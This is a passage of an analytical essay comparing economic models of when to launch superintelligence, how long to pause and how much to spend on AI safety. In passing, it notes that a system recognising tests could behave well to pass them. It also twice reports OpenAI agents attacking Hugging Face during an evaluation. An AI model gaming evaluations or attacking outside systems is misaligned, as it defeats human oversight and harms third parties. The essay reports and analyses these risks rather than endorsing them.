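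The best pause in this case is about 16 months, the combined length of the two fast phases. It is also 16 months if the risk starts at 20%, but only 3.6 months at 5% and more than six years at 80%. Most of these pauses end when a phase ends, because the benefit of waiting longer drops sharply at that point. Their lengths therefore depend largely on how long Bostrom assumes each phase lasts, and he has no measurements to support those assumptions.

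The same assumptions favour building the system sooner and then pausing, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, and safety work lowers the risk by only 5% a year until it is built. From a starting risk of 50%, the best plan would be to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months.

This advice holds only if access to the finished system makes safety research much more productive and the system is safe to keep while researchers study it. The first condition is plausible and fits Amodei's experience with today's models. The second is necessary because Bostrom's model includes no chance that the system causes a catastrophe during the pause. It is harder to accept after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

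Developers could use tests to decide whether to end the pause early or extend it. In Bostrom's testing model, nobody knows the system's true risk, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to that risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 80%. One pass raises the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 83%, and a second pass raises it to 96%. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 10% or 20%, one pass raises the probability of the lower figure only to 53%. Such tests can quickly identify a very dangerous system but are poor at distinguishing a fairly safe system from one twice as dangerous.

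In the scenario above, with the true risk unknown, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the third phase, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom treats test errors as random, but a system that recognised tests and behaved well during them would pass no matter how dangerous it was.

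### What would change the length of the pause

Medical progress without superintelligence would lengthen the pause, because fewer people would die while waiting. Bostrom calculates how much the pause would change if mortality rose or fell just as the system became available:

| Yearly chance of death during the pause | Discount rate | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
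| 2.5% (standard assumption) | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.07% | 3% | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| 0.07% | 1.5% | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

If people became confident that treatments available within five years would slow age-related decline by 90%, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with about the same risk of dying as they now face over ten years. Any specialised AI that slows ageing would therefore also allow more time for safety research.

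Bostrom thinks that if mortality changed suddenly at that point, it would more likely rise than fall. New treatments have to go through trials, while AI just short of superintelligence could quickly help people make biological weapons or start a war. Higher mortality shortens the pause, but even doubling mortality makes little difference unless the starting risk is very high.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

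Governments may want to promise both that AI development will stay below a certain level of danger and that it won't fall far behind a rival's. Gan asks when they can keep both promises. He models a company that can use its computing power to serve customers, improve its AI or do safety research.

The model covers the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff, which carries a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. A risk ceiling limits the hazard to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Under a deadline, no stage of development may come more than 12 months late, roughly how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The companies therefore have 30 months in total.

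Without any safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve its hazard nearly six times. Gan's central assumption is that a month of safety research, using 5% of a company's computing power, removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Using all the computing power makes the research only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. At that speed, each halving takes about three months and the whole task at least 17 months.

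One way for the company to keep both promises is to do only safety research for a year and then follow its original 18-month development path. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company can use the rest for more safety research.

This policy fulfills both promises even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. In that case the total risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no AI services for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the services' value over five years, because the services are worth much more in the later years, when AI is better and computing power is more plentiful.

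Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss of services needed to keep the promises. If a government could be sure that the research was at least as productive as Gan's central assumption, the company could spend seven and a half months on safety first and still serve some customers afterwards. The loss would fall to 4.1% of five years' services, and the risk would again be 8% or less. If productivity might be below 57% of the central assumption, no policy can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline.

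Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan estimates it from the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, so the 8% is not a forecast. The arithmetic of the limits is more reliable. A government that sets a strict ceiling and a short deadline is relying, knowingly or not, on safety research being productive enough to meet both.

Gan's results also challenge Bostrom's advice to pause late. Gan includes the danger of running a powerful system during the pause, and in his main scenario a year's pause works best at the very beginning, when it cuts the total risk from 75% to 15%. After about month 16, even a short pause with the usual amount of safety research makes catastrophe more likely. A later pause becomes better if stronger models make safety research more productive and old safety methods stop working on new systems. When Gan assumes that research productivity triples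 by the end of the takeoff and that half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best pause starts in the tenth month.

If safety research achieved nothing, a rule limiting research on better AI to 7.7% of computing power would stretch the takeoff to 30 months. The longer takeoff would add state hazard, raising the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

### More safety research without a delay

Companies can also do more safety research without postponing anything, by taking computing power from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that if customers gave up the equivalent of about two months of service during the takeoff, the risk of catastrophe could fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it started lower. In the best version, companies do much of the extra research early, when customers lose least and the knowledge can protect every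 later system.

The same paper finds that taking the computing power from research on better AI is sometimes better for customers, even though it delays later systems. This depends partly on how much a company already spends on such research. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, that would make taking the computing power from research the better option for customers.

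### Jones's formula for safety spending

Jones puts the question in terms of money. In his 2025 paper, people choose how much to spend on reducing a one-time extinction risk. They should keep spending until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety, which gives

x/(1 − x) = η × δ × V.

Here x is the share of GDP to spend and δ is the extinction risk. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The number η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V:

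0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

By this estimate, the United States should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk, even if Americans care only about themselves.

Jones then builds a fuller model in which spending has diminishing returns. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal amount is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting future people equal in number to those alive today raises the optimal amount to 29.5%.

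Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of values for the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs.

In the other third, the best amount to spend was almost always zero. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the paper's calculations, this happens if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

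### Why the large percentages are too high

The 15.8% figure fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, using the paper's figure of about $85,000 for GDP per person. That spending would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life.

The mismatch comes from the units. The model's risk reduction is based on ten years of spending, but its cost term is equivalent to only one year of that spending. If all ten years are counted, the best choice under the baseline assumptions is to spend nothing. The simulations use the same equation, so their 8.1% average is also too high. The 1.8% estimate makes sense as a share of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, it would be 0.18% a year, or about $55 billion a year for the United States.

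As in Gan's model, how much to spend depends on how productive safety research is, and large budgets can still be justified if it is more productive than the baseline assumes. The baseline assumes that it takes a full year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, to remove half of the removable risk. If $310 billion could do the same, the corrected model would support spending about 0.5% of GDP a year for ten years, or roughly $165 billion annually, which would remove nearly all of the removable risk.

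Jones's comparison with Covid-19 also supports substantial spending. During the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, removing that risk would have been worth $30,000 a person, and the lost economic activity cost about $3,400 a person. The sacrifice was worthwhile if it prevented at least a ninth of the potential deaths. By the same test, spending 4% of a single year's GDP on AI safety would be worthwhile if it lowered a 1% risk to about 0.97%.

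Jones is cautious about the comparison because the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, but they know much less about how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk from AI.

### What companies and governments actually spend

Actual spending is hard to add up, partly because safety research is difficult to distinguish from other AI research. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The 5% of computing power in Gan's models is an assumption about a typical leading company, not a measurement.

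Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence over four years. That fixed amount would become a much smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company grew. In 2024, Bengio and other researchers called for companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

Government funding for individual projects is far below the spending levels in these models. Canada and Germany have offered Bengio's organisation, LawZero, C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), which is less than half a percent of the US$55 billion a year that Jones's simplest estimate implies for the United States alone.

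Raising spending to that level would take time. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing, $55 billion would pay for 55,000 of them. A government that tried to hire so many at once would probably get much less safety per dollar than one that increased its budget over several years.

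## Whether future generations count

Most of the waiting times and safety budgets above are based only on people alive today. Counting future people as well makes extinction much worse and delay much less important. How much difference this makes depends on how long humanity is likely to last.

### Bostrom's argument for patience

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes a case that looks like the opposite of Bostrom's present one. It estimates how many lives are lost if humanity settles space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people. With lives of about a century, each century of delay would prevent 10²³ lives, or about 30 trillion every second.

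The number is larger still if computers can run conscious minds. Bostrom cites an estimate that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations a second, and puts a human brain at 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each century of delay would then prevent

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per mind = 10³⁸ lives.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could last a billion years, it would lose 1% of its future to a delay of 10 million years, the same expected loss as from a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by a millionth of a percentage point. The number of people per star cancels out of this comparison, so the conclusion doesn't depend on counting simulated minds.

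In the same paper, Bostrom also considers the person-affecting view. On that view, extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of them would live long enough to enjoy the benefits of settling space. Someone who cared only about the people then alive would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that they would die of old age first, which is a reason to move faster. Bostrom quantified this second argument in his 2026 models, including the one with the 97% threshold.

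The two papers are therefore consistent, but their premises lead to very different advice. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of extinction. For people alive today, with a yearly death rate of 0.8%, a ten-year delay improves the chance of living to see a successful launch only if it cuts the risk by at least 6.7 percentage points. At the 2.5% death rate in Bostrom's models, the delay would lower that chance even if it removed the whole risk.

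### Jones's surprising result

In Jones's second model, giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction only if AI doesn't lengthen lives.

His most favourable case for wealth assumes that AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. With risk aversion of 2 and no medical gains, the risk cutoff is 7.1% in his baseline. It falls to 3.1% when he lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, and approaches zero as discounting disappears. Ordinary growth would eventually make people almost as well off as infinite wealth could, so the wealth from AI mainly helps the generations before then, whereas extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

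If AI also halves mortality, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. The effective discount rate, which includes mortality, is now 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant benefit that lasts forever is therefore worth 182 years of that benefit without AI (1/0.0055) and 2,000 years with it (1/0.0005). A risk of up to about 91% (1 − 182/2,000) is then acceptable even if AI creates no extra wealth.

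Most of that gain again comes from additional people. Because the population grows half a percentage point faster every year, after a thousand years it would be about 150 times as large as it would have been otherwise.

To show that permanent growth isn't essential, Jones gives a simpler example with no discounting. A fixed number of people, N, are born each year, each lives for L years, and each year of life has utility u. If AI carries an extinction risk δ, expected welfare per year is

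(1 − δ) × N × L × u.

Doubling life expectancy (L) doubles welfare, which makes up for a risk of up to 50%. But with 100 million births a year, the population also doubles, from 8 billion people living 80 years each to 16 billion living 160 years each. If the population stayed at 8 billion, there would be only 50 million births a year, and people would live the same total number of years as before.

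| What longer lives do to the population | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Make it grow half a point faster every year | 91% |
| Double it once | 50% |
| Leave it unchanged | 0% |

Someone who thinks one life of 160 years is better than two of 80 would accept some risk even in the last case. Without that view, Jones's high cutoffs depend on treating a larger population as the benefit, and people could enlarge the population more safely by having more children.

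Jones's test also leaves out the option of waiting, which gives up very little when the discount rate is so low. In the example with the 91% cutoff, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered a 50% risk by just 2.4 percentage points. Concern for future generations is therefore a poor reason to accept a high risk now if safety research can reduce it.

### Is creating a life a benefit?

Bostrom's large numbers matter only if it is good to create happy people. Many people doubt this, because someone who is never born does not miss anything.

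The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only people now alive count, the second war is about 1% worse, because it kills another 80 million people. Parfit thought it was many times worse. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad retells the example and lists some of what would be lost: future lives, unfinished projects, and all art, science and culture. One can care about those projects and cultures without thinking that each additional life is a benefit. On that view, extinction would be much worse than the deaths alone, but the loss would not grow in proportion to the number of possible people.

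A strict person-affecting view has its own difficulty, because few people accept what it implies. Almost any major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so what governments do now affects who will be alive in 2200. Bostrom notes that on this view, effects on such people give no general moral reason for action. A policy that left them a ruined planet would therefore wrong none of them, as long as their lives were still worth living.

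### Discounting and continuing risk

Even a low discount rate greatly shortens the delay that Bostrom's argument would justify. At 1% a year, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would justify a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. At 0.1%, it would justify about ten years.

Many philosophers reject pure time preference, which discounts future benefits simply because they come later, when lives are at stake. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would count for more than 140 deaths 500 years from now. A better reason to give future benefits less weight is that humanity may not survive to enjoy them.

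Thorstad builds his critique on this point. He starts with a model in which each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% every century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%. People who think extinction is likely in every century should therefore expect a short future and see less value in preventing extinction in this one.

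In the model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v, or ten years of human life at today's value, however high the risk is. If the risk is 2% rather than 20%, the cut is 0.2 percentage points rather than two, but the future it protects is expected to last ten times as long. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, or five years. Even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

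Future centuries may be better or more populous, which raises these values. If a century's value grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth 100 times the first, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v. That is much more than 0.1v but still far from astronomical.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. In the next table, extinction risk is 20% a century during a dangerous period and then falls to a permanently lower level. The entries, from Thorstad's calculations, show the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one:

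| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will be brief and that nearly complete safety will follow. He thinks the usual arguments that humanity will grow wiser lack detail, and that future technology could easily be more dangerous than today's.

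One can accept those doubts and still give the future great weight, because expected value averages over the possibilities. A 10% chance of the bottom-left case would by itself be worth 16 centuries. The expected value is small only if one is very confident that lasting safety is impossible.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) adds that estimates of a vast future often overlook how small risks build up. A reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which would leave humanity about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a billion years. But humanity would still last 100 million years on average, so risks this small leave most of Bostrom's argument intact.

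*High risk, low reward* sets aside the most important possibility here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. An aligned superintelligence might help prevent wars and stop new pathogens, as Bostrom expects. But if it did so by putting one group permanently in charge, it could replace the risk of extinction with another kind of existential catastrophe.

### The danger of standing still

Nuclear war and engineered pathogens would threaten humanity even if nobody built advanced AI. Natural dangers such as asteroids add little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural risk is less than 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. To illustrate human-made risk, they use the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, which comes to 9.5% over a century. Nobody has measured human-made risk without AI, and estimates that include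 AI can't be used in its place.

A background risk of 0.1% a year makes waiting worse for future generations too. If superintelligence would end that risk, a ten-year delay has to lower a 20% launch risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile for them, compared with a millionth of a point if there were no background risk. That is still much less than the 6.7 points needed to make the delay worthwhile for people alive today.

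Binder points out in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that if background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity will eventually go extinct without superintelligence. Even a very dangerous launch would then be better than never launching, provided success would bring lasting safety. This argument supports building superintelligence at some point, but it is compatible with a long delay.

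Aschenbrenner goes further and argues in *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) that faster growth can make humanity safer. He suggests that humanity may be in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not enough wealth to spend heavily on safety.

The simplest version of his later model with Trammell includes only state hazard, the danger of having a given level of technology. If humanity spends 100 years at a level with a 0.1% yearly risk, the total risk is 9.5%. If it passes through in 50 years, the total is 4.9%. If it stays at that level for good, the risk reaches 63% after a thousand years and approaches certainty.

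Moving faster helps only if safer times lie ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could bring them, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. In their fuller model,

yearly hazard = constant × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving it up for safety. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard, but halving x cuts it to a quarter. If people doubled their technology and kept their consumption the same, the hazard would fall by half.

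At first, people in the model are too poor to give up anything, so the hazard rises with technology. Later they give up more and more, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In a simulation with 2% growth and risk aversion of 1.5, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding a human-made catastrophe for good. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of danger.

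### What the model requires

Long-run survival in the model requires risk aversion above 1. Otherwise people value extra consumption too much to keep reducing the hazard, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Safety measures must also be able to reduce danger faster than technology adds to it, so β must exceed α.

Governments must also respond well. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted by a commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that the original model treats policy as one decision by all of humanity. In reality, a rich country might still build a dangerous weapon because it fears a rival. Thorstad similarly argues that each country would rather leave the cost of safety to others. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

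Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, no matter how fast technology advances. In that case, speeding up technology reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero.

### Why the argument is weaker for AI

Step hazard, the danger of creating something new, weakens the case for speed. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the development time, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). The total risk halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the example of building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate, and call the effect of speed ambiguous.

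The size of the risk ahead also matters. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that if today's risk is low and the risk from AI is very high, hurrying towards AI may be worse than stopping. An annual risk of 0.1% adds up to 9.5% over a century, compared with 75% in the AI Futures Project's illustrative takeoff. If the background risk never fell, stopping for ever would still eventually end in catastrophe, but a long delay could be much safer than rushing.

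A rapid takeoff also leaves little time for growing wealth to improve policy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the same 18-month takeoff and places three-quarters of the hazard in the takeoff's last three months. A pause stops step hazard, while state hazard continues but shrinks as researchers learn more. Researchers can therefore use the time that Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as exposure to make AI safer.

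Some readers have nevertheless used the model to argue for faster AI. The newsletter Faster, Please! concludes in *AI acceleration* that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. The result also concerns technology as a whole, so it does not show that speeding up AI ahead of the defences against it would be safe.

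Their latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a society can delay superintelligence without giving up economic growth. In the 2024 simulation, ordinary growth of 2% a year is enough to lower the hazard.

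## Whether expected value is the right test, and who may decide

Expected value suits an insurer, who covers thousands of houses and can correct a bad estimate when the next year's claims arrive. Humanity can't correct an estimate after extinction, and estimates of the risk of extinction from AI range from about 0.1% to near certainty. Economists and lawyers have proposed other ways to decide. No rule settles who may apply it, which matters because a few companies could take a risk that falls on everyone.

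### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that rare disasters can overwhelm an expected-value calculation when their probability falls only slowly as their size grows, a pattern called a "fat tail".

Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. With a risk aversion of 2, these disasters lower utility by roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 units. Each one adds about 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the total would be about 0.11.

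Weitzman argues that ignorance produces fat tails. Extreme events are so rare that past data can't show how quickly their probability falls with severity, so a careful forecaster has to allow for a slow fall. His "dismal theorem" states that the expected loss then grows without limit as one puts a higher value on avoiding the end of civilisation. He called this a "generalized precautionary principle", but asked whether it would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. His list of comparable dangers includes "runaway computer systems", though he found climate change more worrying.

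The main rebuttal, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), notes that the theorem requires utility to fall towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, and no real society behaves like that. The theorem also contains no policies, so it can't show which precautions are worth their cost. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem on three climate models and found that two did not support it, while the third did at low discount rates.

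The theorem matters little in Jones's models of AI, because they assign death zero utility, which makes extinction a limited loss. It matters more for people who fear outcomes worse than death. But AI might also bring unlimited gains, which in Jones's models justify almost any risk at a risk aversion of 1. If the possible loss and the possible gain are both infinite, expected value can't be used to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

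Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas behind his work than to its technicalities. Nordhaus offers a practical way to use those ideas. Planners deciding how far houses should stand from an earthquake fault can repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the safe distance soon stops changing, they can ignore even rarer ones. If it keeps growing, their answer depends on events they know almost nothing about.

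### Precaution in both directions

The precautionary principle, in its simplest form, is to hold back from anything that might cause irreparable harm until more is known. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause as an application of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that a strong version of the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks.

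For AI, the principle doesn't determine which uncertainty to be pessimistic about. About 62 million people die each year, and most of those deaths are nearly certain without new medicine, while an AI catastrophe and cures from AI are both only possible. A cautious person could assume the worst about the catastrophe and reject AI, or assume the worst about medicine without AI and demand it.

A stricter rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction counts as much as an even chance. It also doesn't clearly settle whether to build advanced AI, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity without it. Sunstein defends the rule only when the worst case is catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities, and avoiding the catastrophe does not require giving up too much.

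Another option is to minimise the largest possible regret. If the choice is between launching now and a ten-year delay that would make a dangerous system safe, this rule favours waiting, because a mistaken launch would kill 8 billion people, while a needless delay would lead to at most about 620 million deaths. If the choice is between launching and never launching, the rule favours launching on Bostrom's figures. A mistaken launch would shorten the average person's life by 40 years, but if people wrongly gave up a safe superintelligence, the average person would lose 1,360 years. For people who accept Bostrom's figures, the rule therefore supports a delay but not a permanent ban.

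### The value of keeping options open

Even people who accept expected value as the test have a reason to delay an irreversible choice. Suppose an AI system would be worth 100 units if it is safe and would do 300 units of harm if it isn't, with a 20% chance that it is unsafe. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 units. If two years of tests would show whether the system is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit by 5%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 95 = 76 units, because people would launch the system only if it were safe.

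The difference of 56 units is the option value of waiting. It disappears if we learn nothing from the tests, in which case waiting and then launching is worth only 16 units. It also disappears if a rival launches in the meantime. The decision to wait is also irreversible for people who die during the wait.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that raises economic growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses. Each sector of the economy can adopt it, but some will be unable to switch back if disaster strikes. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

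In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is dangerous, it causes a disaster after 20 years on average. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The least risky sectors should adopt it first. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector.

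Surprisingly, if the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, adoption should take almost 60 years. The harm grows as fast as the technology improves, so a better technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which is 4%. At that rate, the present value of a yearly loss that grows by 2.6% is 71 times the first year's loss, compared with 500 times for one that grows by 3.8%. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, the effect reverses, and faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

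Private companies will adopt AI too early if they bear only part of the harm it causes. They may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting companies adopt AI freely in safer sectors, while keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen.

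They assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers harms that come to light only through use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Looking only at the first period, AI is a bad bet, because 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But wide use would reveal the damage, and a regulator could then stop it. The second period is therefore worth 0.7, and the total is 0.5. Learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 25% to 40%. (A sign error in the manuscript's formula would make it 67%.)

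How learning should change the speed of adoption depends on whether people can undo it:

| How harm comes to light | People can undo adoption | People can't undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower if AI looked worthwhile anyway; sometimes faster if it didn't |
| Through time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower if AI looked worthwhile anyway; otherwise no change |

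Gans means harms such as job losses and misinformation, which a regulator can observe and respond to. Laboratory tests may miss these harms because they depend on how millions of people behave. But responding to harms after they appear does not help if the first serious failure kills everyone, and the same objection applies to Barnett's argument about learning from accidents.

### Adaptive speed limits

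*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. It models a company that is more willing to take risks than society is and may know more than the regulator. The regulator caps how far the company can scale up its technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

They prove that this adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and however much it likes risk. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. An upper limit is enough because the company already wants to go too fast. If it chooses to go slower than the limit, it has probably learned something worrying or is waiting for more information, and its caution benefits society too.

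The result supports Amodei's waiting period between models if a regulator can lengthen or shorten it, but it doesn't show that 60 to 90 days is the right length. The model behind the result also has only one company, so it leaves out the risk that a cap would let a rival take the lead. The regulator needs good evidence. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month, and an attack like that should lead a regulator to tighten an adaptive limit.

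### A tenth of humanity, or a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, although he notes that many people consider extinction worse.

Someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably prefer the gamble, which offers a 90% chance that nobody dies and nobody mourns. Someone who thinks the gamble is worse has to value something beyond those people's lives, such as future generations or human culture.

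This concern can change the decision. Suppose extinction is k times as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, and a successful launch raises welfare by a fraction g. The risk cutoff is then

g/(g + k).

Jones's 29% cutoff, which assumes fast growth and halved mortality, implies g is about 0.41. If extinction is k = 10 times as bad as the individual deaths, the cutoff falls to about 4%. Without the medical gains, the same change in k lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to about 0.5%. Economists can't infer k from what people pay for seat belts or safer jobs, because those choices concern only individual deaths.

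### Who bears the risk and who gains

People who agree on the odds may still disagree about taking them, because a year of life is worth more, compared with extra income, to someone who is already rich. In Jones's first model, the growth from AI has to exceed the yearly extinction risk multiplied by the value of a year of life. With 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk varies widely:

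| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 4% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0.8% |

Poorer people should therefore accept more risk than richer ones, though at a risk aversion of 1 the range is only 1.5% to 1.9%. The finding is a weak basis for taking risks on behalf of the world's poor, because the formula breaks down at very low incomes and assumes that poor people would share in the growth. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents largely wrote, gives an example in which AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households. Those households would bear the danger and end up 25% poorer even if everything went well.

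Surveys suggest that the public is wary. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. Neither figure measures how much risk people would accept for a cure for cancer or dementia, which is what the risk cutoffs describe.

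A US vote would have more legitimacy than a company's decision, but it wouldn't amount to everyone's consent. Americans are about 4% of the people who would bear the risk. Children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote, and people who voted against a launch would face the same danger as those who voted for it.

### Races that nobody wants to lose

Competition can lead developers to take risks that even they consider too high. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to launch an AI worth V at a cost of I. The launch succeeds with probability π, and otherwise each rival suffers a loss of D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

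leader: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: −(1 − π) × D.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 200 and π is 50%. The leader can expect to lose 60 and the follower 100. Each developer would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody launched. The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Raising D to 1,000 would make a launch far worse for everyone, but leading would still be better than following by the same 40.

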